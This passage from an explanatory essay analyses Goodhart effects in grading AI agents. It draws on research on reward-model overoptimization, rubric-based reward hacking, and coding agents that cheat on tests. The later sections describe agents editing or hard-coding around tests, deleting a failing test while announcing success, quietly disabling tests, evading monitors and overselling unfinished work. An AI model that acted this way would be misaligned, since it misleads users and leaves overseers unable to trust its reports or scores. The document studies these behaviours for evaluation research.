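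One lenient grader checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. The model learned to cite eight features when only three mattered. By the end, the grader gave the model 0.94, but the model's true reward had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. A grader with an outdated copy of the policy did little harm because it still mostly ranked explanations correctly, even though its scores were wrong.

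On a second software implementation, the slopes were 0.565 and 0.175, a ratio of 3.2 compared with 2.3 originally. The interval for the new ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the slopes kept their order but the size of the effect remains uncertain. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), who added random errors to the grading of school mathematics and found false rejections more damaging than false passes. Both findings can probably be right, because an agent can learn to pad if padding reliably earns credit, but it can't learn to attract credit that a grader gives at random.

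### From Gao's curves to strong, weak and benign Goodhart

The best-known evidence that selection can first raise and then lower true quality comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model as the measure of true quality, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, that score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the output from what the language model normally produces. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

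They attributed its two terms to different effects. The regressional part is the amount by which α falls short of the slope of the small model's own score, which is the share of the optimization that went into selecting noise. They attributed β, the term that makes quality fall, mostly to the extremal effect, because they expected reward models to fail on outputs unlike their training data. They argued that normally distributed noise cannot cause a fall, so either the noise had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work. The results on tails make the first possibility a serious one. Lucky error on familiar kinds of work can also make quality fall under best-of-n, so a fall doesn't by itself establish an extremal effect.

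The later paper *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) represents selection as a pass mark that rises without limit, and classifies the outcomes by what happens to the work above it.

| Outcome | Work above a rising pass mark | Conditions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Score and quality stay correlated, and quality approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed quality, independent light-tailed error |
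| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but quality still approaches its maximum | Normal quality, normal error |
| Weak | Expected quality stays below some level short of the maximum | Light-tailed quality, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Expected quality falls to its minimum | Light-tailed quality, heavy-tailed error that is largest for bad work |

The market-report drafts are a benign case. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when quality and error are normally distributed, selection stays benign even if the two are correlated, provided quality varies more than error. If a is the variance of quality, b that of the error and c their covariance, expected quality rises by (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) for each point added to the pass mark, which equals the reliability when c is zero.

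The weak case comes from earlier work that assumed independent error, including *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso. They studied training with a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They proved that if the error has heavy tails, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score at almost no penalty while being no more useful than before. When they measured actual reward models, the tails looked light. Heavier tails make matters worse when error is independent, but in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, a lighter tail makes quality fall faster, because only very bad work can then receive a very large error.

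### What tail data can reveal before deployment

Before using best-of-n, someone can grade a sample of the agent's work properly and check whether the highest-scoring work is worse than average. If it is, more attempts will hurt. Gui and colleagues tested this check by setting a limit on n from half of their data and measuring its effect on the other half. The limit clearly helped in nine of 130 trials. The check ranked a trial where the limit helped above one where it didn't 98% of the time, although the grader's ordinary accuracy at ordering pairs did almost as well, at 97%. For work known to be bad, one can also plot the logarithm of the share scoring above s. If the curve drops ever more steeply as s rises, the tail is light, and if it flattens out, the tail is heavy.

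Scores without such grading are much less informative. In the same trials, the spread of the top scores was a worse guide than a coin toss. Yano and colleagues estimate n* from ungraded scores by splitting them statistically into two groups and assuming that the higher-scoring group contains the correct answers. In 11% of their cases, the wrong answers had the higher mean score.

A sample of attempts cannot show that a grader is reliable for selecting from a larger number of attempts. Suppose the grader is reliable except in the top 0.01% of its ranking, which it fills with worthless work. On a quality scale of 0 to 100, this lowers the expected quality of the best of 100 attempts by at most one point, too small a drop for a trial of that size to detect. With 10,000 attempts, the top-ranked one is worthless 63% of the time.

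## Extremal effects: work unlike anything the criterion was calibrated on

An extremal effect occurs when selection pressure moves the work outside the range the criterion was calibrated on, where the old link between score and quality fails. This involves no luck, whereas luck can put a bad draft at the top of a ranking even when all the drafts are of a familiar kind.

### Model insufficiency and change of regime

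Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In *model insufficiency*, one relationship between the work and its quality holds everywhere, but the criterion is a simplified version of it that fits only the region people observed. They write

M = G(s) + G′(s)

where s is the state of the world (here, the deliverable) and G′(s) is the error that the simplification introduces. The mark does not denote a derivative. Their example is a curve from which somebody dropped the higher-order terms because they were small in the available data.

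The earlier example of a rubric that rewards cited sources fits this form. Suppose the rubric gives two points for each source, but k sources are really worth 2k − 0.005k² points to the reader, because each further source adds a little less and eventually makes the report worse. The error is 0.005k², which is at most 4.5 points for reports with 5 to 30 sources. A report with 30 sources scores 60, and its sources are worth 55.5. If an agent cites 400 sources, its report scores 800, but the sources are worth 0.

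In a *change of regime*, the relationship itself differs between regions:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a

Suppose an agent speeds up a web page, and a benchmark scores the speed from 0 to 100. Up to 90, the agent gains speed by shrinking images and tidying code. Visitors see the same page and quality equals the score, so x = 0. Above 90, the agent can gain more speed only by removing content. If visitors value the lost content at 40 points, then y = −40, and a page that scores 92 has a quality of 52. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the measuring instrument can also cause a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a storm beyond its design limits. A language-model judge that can process only the first fifty pages of a report is another such instrument.

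The two forms differ in how well earlier data can predict them. A careful study of reports with 5 to 30 sources could in principle detect the slight curvature, although with noisy scores it would take a great many reports. But studying web pages that score below 90, however many, would not show what happens above 90.

### An ordinary score can still be extreme

Manheim and Garrabrant define the extremal effect in terms of extreme proxy values, which suggests very high scores. Their reasoning is more general, because the link between proxy and goal can fail wherever the work differs in relevant ways from the work on which people observed that link. A deliverable can fall outside the range the criterion was calibrated on and still get an ordinary score.

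Suppose a company has for years set a pass mark of 70 out of 100 for its analysts' reports and has been satisfied with the reports it accepted. Analysts typically reached 70 with sound figures and patchy formatting. An agent now reaches 70 with perfect formatting and unreliable figures. The company has no experience of how good such a report is, so the effect is extremal even though the pass mark is modest and the agent's score is in the middle of the usual range. Choosing agents' reports with lower scores would not avoid the effect.

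### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

More competent people usually do better on both the qualities that are checked and those that aren't, but an optimizer can improve the checked ones alone. Wang and Huang (2026) model this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They adapt 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people with several tasks shift effort towards the ones that are easy to measure.

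In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides a budget of effort B among several qualities of a deliverable. Each quality rises with the effort spent on it, at a diminishing rate. The user's total value is the sum of the qualities, each multiplied by its true weight w. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing a similar sum with different weights:

- for a checked quality, λr + (1 − λ)w
- for an unchecked quality, (1 − λ)w

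Here r is the weight the evaluation gives to the checked quality. The *alignment gap* λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the user's own aims, drives the agent's behaviour.

In one example, an agent divides an effort budget of 1 between two qualities, one checked and one unchecked. Both have a true weight of 1, the reward weight is 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent with no alignment gap splits its effort evenly, so each quality is √0.5, or about 0.707, and the total value is about 1.414.

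With an alignment gap of 0.9, the effective weights are 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 for the checked quality and 0.1 for the unchecked one. The agent maximizes √e₁ + 0.1√e₂, where the two efforts sum to 1. At the maximum, a little more effort would add the same amount to either term, so √e₂ = 0.1√e₁. This gives e₁ = 1/1.01 = 0.990 and e₂ = 0.010. The checked quality rises to 0.995, the unchecked one falls to 0.100, and the total value falls to 1.095, a loss of 23%.

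The same set-up explains why the user trusts the score. Suppose the user has dealt only with people who divide their effort evenly, though the more competent ones have a larger budget. For all of them, the total value is exactly twice the checked quality, so the checked quality appears to predict the total value perfectly. The last column of the table shows the total value that this rule predicts for the agent's work.

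| Alignment gap | Checked quality | Unchecked quality | Total value | Total value expected from the checked quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 0.1 | 0.743 | 0.669 | 1.412 | 1.487 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 1.342 | 1.789 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 1.095 | 1.990 |

This is model insufficiency. Total value is always the sum of the two qualities, but estimating it by doubling one of them worked only while they were equal. At an alignment gap of 0.5, the user already overestimates the work's value by a third, although the work is only 5% worse than it could be.

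The 23% loss is relative to the best the same agent could have done, which may differ from what a person would have done. Total value grows with the square root of the budget, so an equally lopsided agent with a budget of 1.67 would deliver 1.414 again. A strong agent that neglects the unchecked quality can produce more valuable work than a weaker but balanced person, though users will still overrate it.

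### How much depends on the assumptions

Wang and Huang prove that some distortion occurs whenever the evaluation omits a quality and the alignment gap is above zero. They conclude that reward hacking, an agent's pursuit of a high score without the intended result, is a structural equilibrium that nobody can simply patch. They do not prove that the distortion is large. In the example, an alignment gap of 0.1 reduces the value by about a tenth of one percent.

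Another assumption of the model is that effort on one quality does not improve any other. Wang and Huang acknowledge that careful reasoning may improve accuracy and coherence together, which would reduce the distortion. Suppose a fifth of the effort on the checked quality also counted towards the unchecked one. An agent with an alignment gap of 0.9 would then put all its effort into the checked quality and reach a total of 1.447, compared with a best possible total of 1.5. The loss would shrink from 23% to under 4%. How badly an agent's work departs from its score therefore depends heavily on how much the skills behind the checked qualities also improve the unchecked ones, which needs to be tested by experiment.

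When a judge reads the whole deliverable and gives one overall score, that score distorts the agent's work only to the extent that the judge overlooks or misjudges something. Wang and Huang argue that a single score loses the most information because it provides only one dimension of feedback, but their own model does not support this. In the model, if the score weighted both qualities as the user does, the agent would divide its effort evenly and lose nothing.

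The paper also proposes predicting distortion with an index, calculated by dividing a quality's effective weight by its true weight. Under the proposed rule, a checked quality receives too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. The worked example contradicts this rule, because the checked quality has an index of 1 and still receives 99% of the effort. Distortion depends on how a quality's index compares with those of the other qualities, which in this example is 1 against 0.1.

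Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, and conjecture that a capable enough agent would begin to degrade its own evaluation. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 40 tools give 820. Five checks per tool would then cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 24% with 40. This count treats every quality as equally important, though, and a single test of the finished product can cover many interactions.

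The paper contains no experiments. Some of the best evidence on its central idea comes from hiring, where researchers could observe both a piece of writing and the effort behind it.

### Cover letters before and after AI writing tools

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a platform where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely it fitted the particular job. Click data showed how long each worker took between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT appeared, this took about a minute and a half on average.

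In that early period, the tailoring score was a useful sign of quality. When the same worker doubled the time spent, the score rose by about 0.4 points. Among hired workers, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. A score one standard deviation higher helped an applicant with employers as much as bidding $26 less.

In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals in the early period. That is 2.3 of the old standard deviations above the old mean, a range that only a few of the most diligent applicants used to reach. With the tool, when the same worker spent twice as long, the score was about 0.2 points lower. In the later period as a whole, the tailoring score did not predict five-star completion (coefficient −0.0001,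 standard error 0.0026).

The time a worker spent still predicted good results almost as well as before. With score, price and reputation held constant, doubling the time was associated with a 3.5 percentage point higher chance of five-star completion in the early period and a 3.2 point higher chance in the later one. Effort, or the ability behind it, had been a common cause of tailored proposals and good work. In the later period it was still linked to good work but no longer to tailored proposals. Ratings exist only for workers whom employers hired, and the later sample has just 1,659 of them, but the pattern is what a common cause would produce.

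*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data from the same platform but measured tailoring more simply, by the keyword overlap between the letter and the job post. After the tool's launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51.8%, and the correlation with job offers became negative. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and tailoring also lost value in letters written without it.

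Most workers sent the tool's draft with little or no change. When the same worker spent one standard deviation more time on editing, the chance of an offer rose by 0.29 percentage points, about two thirds of the average offer rate for such applications. Galdin and Silbert found that extra time lowered the tailoring score of AI-written proposals. Together, the results suggest that workers' edits made the letters more appealing to employers even though they scored lower on the old criterion, although the studies measured time differently.

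*Labor market signals*, accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics in 2026, points to another reason why better-looking letters may not help. It reports that language models improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but mainly in standard passages that have less influence on recruiters. The applicants received no more invitations to interview.

The damage from a failed criterion depends on what other information people can use. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. In the actual market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the five months after the launch. Employers had begun to rely more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. The two findings are compatible, because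 the simulation removes all the information in proposals, and completion is a coarse measure of how well somebody did a job. But the 19% and 14% come from a model, and nobody has observed effects of that size.

### Complex prose in scientific manuscripts

The tailoring score lost its value as a sign of quality, while a similar sign in research papers changed direction. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed preprints, which are papers posted online before or alongside formal publication. The study measured the complexity of the prose by sentence and word length. As a proxy for quality, it recorded whether papers posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

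More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI writing, but a lower chance among papers whose abstracts had the statistical marks of a language model. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Their explanation is that precise and complex writing used to take effort and a command of the subject, so it was a rough sign of careful research, but a language model can produce it about anything.

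The papers written with AI help were more complex on average, but the reversal does not depend on unusually high complexity. The same degree of complexity can be a good sign in one paper and a bad sign in another. The regime depends on how the text was written, not on whether M passes some value. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this kind of regime change, in which the process that generates the data differs. A reader who sees only the finished paper may not know which regime it belongs to.

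The study does not establish that using a language model caused anything. Weaker researchers may have been quicker to adopt the tools. The detector uses only abstracts and probably misses papers whose authors heavily rework the model's text, so careless papers may be overrepresented among those it flags. Many of the papers had also had little time to pass peer review. The data end before reasoning models arrived, and the relationship may have changed again since.

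### Training against a rubric: errors by the grader

Training on rubric scores directly optimizes a model to meet a criterion, whereas nobody designed the writing tools to exploit employers' or reviewers' rules of thumb. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Another language model graded every answer against the rubric, and the score was the reward. The model being trained saw the question but never the rubric.

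Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, the strong grader agreed with the majority of a reference panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

The design separates faults in the training grader from faults in the rubric, which usually occur together. If the panel and the grader apply the same rubric to the same answer and disagree, the grader is probably at fault. If the panel's models prefer one answer when judging with the rubric and another when judging without it, the rubric is at fault.

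To measure the grader's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 training steps what share of the criteria newly credited by the training grader were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, this share rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern as the small one in the medical runs with the weak grader.

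The initial agreement rates described a model's answers before it was trained against the grader. For the weak grader, they became a poorer guide as training changed the answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the outcome of training depends on how accurate the reward is among high-quality answers, and that overall measures of accuracy can miss this.

Yet the kinds of error hardly changed. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. In some cases the answer met only part of a compound requirement, in others it implied what the rubric required it to state, and in the rest it made a related but different claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both graders and throughout training. So the model seems to have produced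 more and more of the kinds of answer that had always misled the grader, rather than answers that made it fail in new ways. This part of the study is as much an example of training with a lenient grader as of an extremal effect.

The panel is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that does not need it. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then compared how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the model already does what the rubric asks without being shown it. This measure's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak grader, it stopped improving around the middle of training, at about the same time as the panel's score, though nothing in the training score suggested stopping.

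### A correct grader and an incomplete rubric

The second comparison is the clearer example of an extremal effect, because better grading did not remove the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The panel's models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

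On a seven-point scale, the trained model's ratings in medicine rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. In science, overall quality fell by less, and the trained model won 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric. With the weak grader, overall quality fell about twice as much in medicine and about five times as much in science.

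Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the result to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. They classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalize something undesirable or require the judge to check that a statement is true. It is understandable that rubrics are written this way, because a doctor can list the points that a good answer should mention, but not all the ways in which an answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

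During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the gain added roughly 13 points out of 100 to the rubric score, and the loss subtracted less than 0.2. Answers became longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. In Wang and Huang's terms, completeness was the checked quality and conciseness was nearly unchecked.

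The judges without a rubric are also language models and could share a bias toward short answers. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not test whether reweighting the rubrics would change the outcome, so the presence criteria are a plausible but undemonstrated cause. On HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the strong grader kept improving to the end. That result is inconclusive, because HealthBench also gives 76.1% of its weight to presence criteria, and the judges' preference again reversed when they judged without the rubric.

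Calling this an extremal effect also requires assuming that fuller answers were generally better among those the untrained model wrote. That is likely for short answers that leave out half of what a patient needs to know, but much less likely for answers that already cover the important points.

### Longer answers and a length limit

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, optimized for surface features much more strongly. They trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length, not for correct answers. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%.

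Most of the wrong responses lacked a properly formatted answer. The share of responses that had one fell from 90% to 11%. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, but that figure is based on only about 35 answers. The model was instructed to put its answer on the last line, and each response was limited to 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half of training, so many responses probably hit the limit before reaching the answer.

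If so, the study contains a sharp change of regime. Extra length did no harm to the answer as long as the last line still fitted within the limit, but cut it off just beyond that point. The reward kept rising up to about 308 words, which was over the limit. Sahoo and Shenk note that the model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and that a test with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations.

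They had also built a score, from 0 to 1, for how lawyerly a response looks, and hoped to use it to detect this kind of failure. On a smaller set of 84 questions, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training. After training, they clustered tightly near 0.99, and almost all the responses were wrong. Higher scores had gone with slightly lower accuracy even before training, so training did not break a valid link between the two. The score depends almost entirely on length, so it could no longer be used to distinguish responses once nearly all of them filled the length limit.

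## Adversarial effects: work aimed at the check

Nobody showed the legal model in the last example how its reward worked, but a coding agent can often open the test file, read what the tests require, and write its code to pass them. Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial effects into two classes, depending on whether the person in charge gave the agent its incentive to influence the score.

### Adversarial misalignment and Campbell's law

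In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent has a goal of its own and knows that somebody will later select by a metric. It makes its own selection first, so that the later one serves its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant link this case to Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more others will corrupt it. Their model is

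M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X

G_R and M_R are the goal and metric of the person in charge, G_A and M_A are the agent's, and X is anything else that affects the score.

Suppose a client asks an agent for reports on which software to buy, and the agent's supplier wants to sell its own products. G_R is the accuracy of a report. X is +1 if the writing is polished, which the grader mistakes for accuracy, and −1 if it is clumsy. G_A is +1 if the report favours the supplier and −1 if it favours a competitor. The agent hands over only reports where G_A · X is +1, so the reports favouring the supplier are polished and those favouring competitors are clumsy. Half of the reports still favour competitors, so counting recommendations does not reveal the bias.

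The client then accepts reports that score at least 1. If accuracy follows a standard normal distribution, half of the polished reports pass and 2.3% of the clumsy ones do. About 96% of the accepted reports therefore favour the supplier, compared with half if the agent had not selected first. When X can take any value, the agent also tends to select work with X far from zero, which makes the client's scores noisier.

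### Cobra effects

In a *cobra effect*, the person in charge creates the agent's interest in the score, usually with an incentive:

agent's goal afterwards = agent's goal before + M_R

Wang and Huang's weighted objective has the same structure, with the alignment gap λ setting how much the score counts.

In the normal, causal form, the agent finds and changes a cause of the score that people overlooked or treated as constant. For example, a test result depends on the test file as well as the code. People who trust a pass usually assume the test file is fixed, so an agent that edits it can raise M without changing G. In the non-causal form, the agent only applies selection pressure. It might try fifty versions against the visible tests and submit the one that passes the most. This selection worsens a regressional effect or produces an extremal one.

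When developers train an agent on graders' scores, or a user tells it to make the tests pass, the agent fits the cobra effect better than adversarial misalignment. It didn't need to start with a goal that conflicts with the user's, because the training or the instruction gave it one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

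Imitation seems to matter as well as incentives. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, but most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which an agent interested only in acceptance would have had little reason to do. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

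### Who causes the gap, and what form it takes

Manheim and Garrabrant note that an agent can produce an adversarial effect through any of the other mechanisms. "Adversarial" therefore describes who causes the gap, while "regressional" and "extremal" describe its statistical form, so both kinds of label can apply to one deliverable.

| What the agent does | Form of the gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
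| Selects its own attempts by score | Regressional | Has the judge score twenty drafts and submits only the winner |
| Pushes a scored feature beyond the familiar range | Extremal | Cites four hundred sources because the rubric counts them |
| Changes another cause of the score | Causal | Edits the tests |

The first row shows why the cause matters even when the statistics are familiar. In the earlier example, the best of twenty drafts scored about 86 and had a quality of about 73. A client who ordered all twenty knows that the average draft scores 60 and can apply the shrinkage rule. If the agent chooses privately and delivers only the best draft from each batch with its score, the client sees scores that average 86 and assumes that is the agent's normal standard. Shrinking 86 towards a mean of 86 changes nothing, so the client overestimates the work by about 13 points.

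### Tests that contradict the specification

When an agent passes its tests, it is usually hard to tell whether it solved the task or exploited the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by giving agents tests that no correct program can pass. It adapts tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and from the software repairs in SWE-bench. In the *one-off* version of a task, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 5 where the specification implies 4. In the *conflicting* version, the tests require both answers. Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered SWE-bench task whose tests the original solution or an empty patch could still pass.

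The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that contradicted the specification. Any pass therefore violated the instructions. GPT-5, the best-performing model in that 2025 study, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

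On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with loosely worded instructions to 1% with the strictest wording. The loosest version told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so it is debatable whether a pass under that wording is cheating. The main results don't have this problem because they used the strict wording.

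These rates describe what agents do when they can't succeed honestly, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A clear violation can also leave only a small gap, since a program with a special case for one altered test gives a wrong answer for that input but may be right for all others.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three newer Anthropic models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All of these passes were on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. The figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because Ghosh allowed agents to edit the tests and gave them three submissions. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but in Ghosh's tests Opus cheated far less than the weaker Sonnet.

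The two studies also differ on what prompts an agent to cheat. Zhong and colleagues suggested that failure makes agents more inclined to cheat, since allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. But extra submissions also give an agent more chances to cheat, which could produce the same rise. In Ghosh's runs, the number of failed test runs in a row did not predict cheating, and in 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the special case before running any test. Those agents had apparently read the tests, noticed the contradiction and coded around it.

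### Three marks of work aimed at a check

A deliverable can bear three marks of gaming, and each can occur without the other two.

*Dependence on the particular check* means that the agent would have produced different work if it had faced another check of the same requirements. All 55 of Ghosh's cheats depended on the check in this way, because each program contained a special case for the faulty test. None of the agents left an edited test behind. When Ghosh asked them for a final report, all 55 disclosed the special case, and one explained that the tests passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Sonnet and Opus did not mention it unprompted in any of 52 cases, but they mostly wrote no text for the user, and the session ended as soon as the tests passed. Such silence leaves the user uninformed, but it is not a false report.

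*A changed measurement* can come about by accident. Suppose an agent speeding up a build removes a folder from the list that the test runner loads. It has never read the tests in that folder, some of which were failing, and it mentions the change in its summary. The score rises, although the agent did not aim at the check and hid nothing. Something similar happened in Ghosh's pilot, where a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, edited a contradictory test in nine of twelve runs and then declared the task done. Its instructions did not forbid the edit. Labeling the runs by actions alone would have classed them as lies, although the model reported the edit every time. Unlike the change in the build example, these edits depended on reading the test.

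*A misleading report* does not require studying or altering a check. For example, an agent might translate eight of a book's ten chapters and announce a complete translation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a less clear-cut case, in which an agent failed to convert one of a project's tests, deleted it, and announced that the tests were converted. If the user accepts work based on the agent's summary, the summary is part of the measurement, and a false one raises the score directly.

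An adversarial effect requires an agent to act on its knowledge of the criterion, and only behavior that depends on the check comes close to meeting that definition. An accidental change to the measurement is causal in form but not adversarial. A false summary is adversarial if the agent wrote it to win acceptance, but this is often hard to establish from the summary alone.

Some cheating does not lower the quality of the deliverable. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it *solution contamination* when an agent solves a test task with information it was not supposed to have. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of the passes by 22 models on a set of cybersecurity challenges. The models often cheated by searching for published solutions. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without the cheated passes. The answers were correct, but the score overstated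 the agents' skill. A client who only wants a problem solved would be glad if the agent looked up the solution.

### Rates in real sessions and staged tasks

Zhang's study, from the research organisation Transluce, covers about 8,600 real coding sessions from the public collection SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. A language-model judge looked for *overselling*, such as declaring unfinished work done or concealing errors, and for *monitor evasion*, where an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

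Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. The headline figure of about 2% applies only to that collection. The rates in Transluce's own sessions were 0.1% and 0.0%, and the rate of severe overselling across both collections was about 1%. Zhang warns against comparing models because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, and the same caution applies to comparing the two collections. Overselling is also a broader category than adversarial effects, since an agent can overstate its certainty without aiming at any acceptance criterion.

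In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 staged scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. The intervals are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 4.1%.

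Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent met the stated goal but harmed the other team, which looks more like a gap in the requirements than work aimed at a check. The 62.8% is therefore an upper limit on how often that model gamed the criterion in these scenarios.

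*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) divides passes that agents had not earned into "violating" and "neutral" ones. The share of violating passes can change quickly between versions of a model, and between tasks for the same version. On SWE-Bench Pro, 68% of the passes examined for GPT-5.6 Sol were violating, but none of those for the later GPT-6 Astra were. The share was 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. On MCP Atlas, a different benchmark, none of 295 Fable 5 passes were violating.

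When cheating is common, the score can become useless even to people who know about the cheating. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Decoder reported that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated the attempts to cheat, and that METR considered none of these values reliable.

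### Does the label require intent?

Some evaluators do make intent a condition. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives a score of zero when a model "intentionally cheated" and the exploit reached the graded work. This rule changed the scores of 8 of 2,912 trials, and the models rank the same with or without it. The condition avoids penalizing an agent that finds a flaw in the grader by accident. It also keeps extremal cases from being counted as adversarial. The model that learned to pad medical answers without ever seeing the rubric was also pursuing a score, and the term "adversarial" would mean little if it covered every such case.

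Intent also helps predict an agent's behavior. An agent that knowingly acts against the user's wishes may do the same on other tasks and behave better only when watched. Zhang describes agents that reasoned they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. That reasoning, together with the disabled tests, is better evidence of how the agents will behave in the future than the disabled tests alone.

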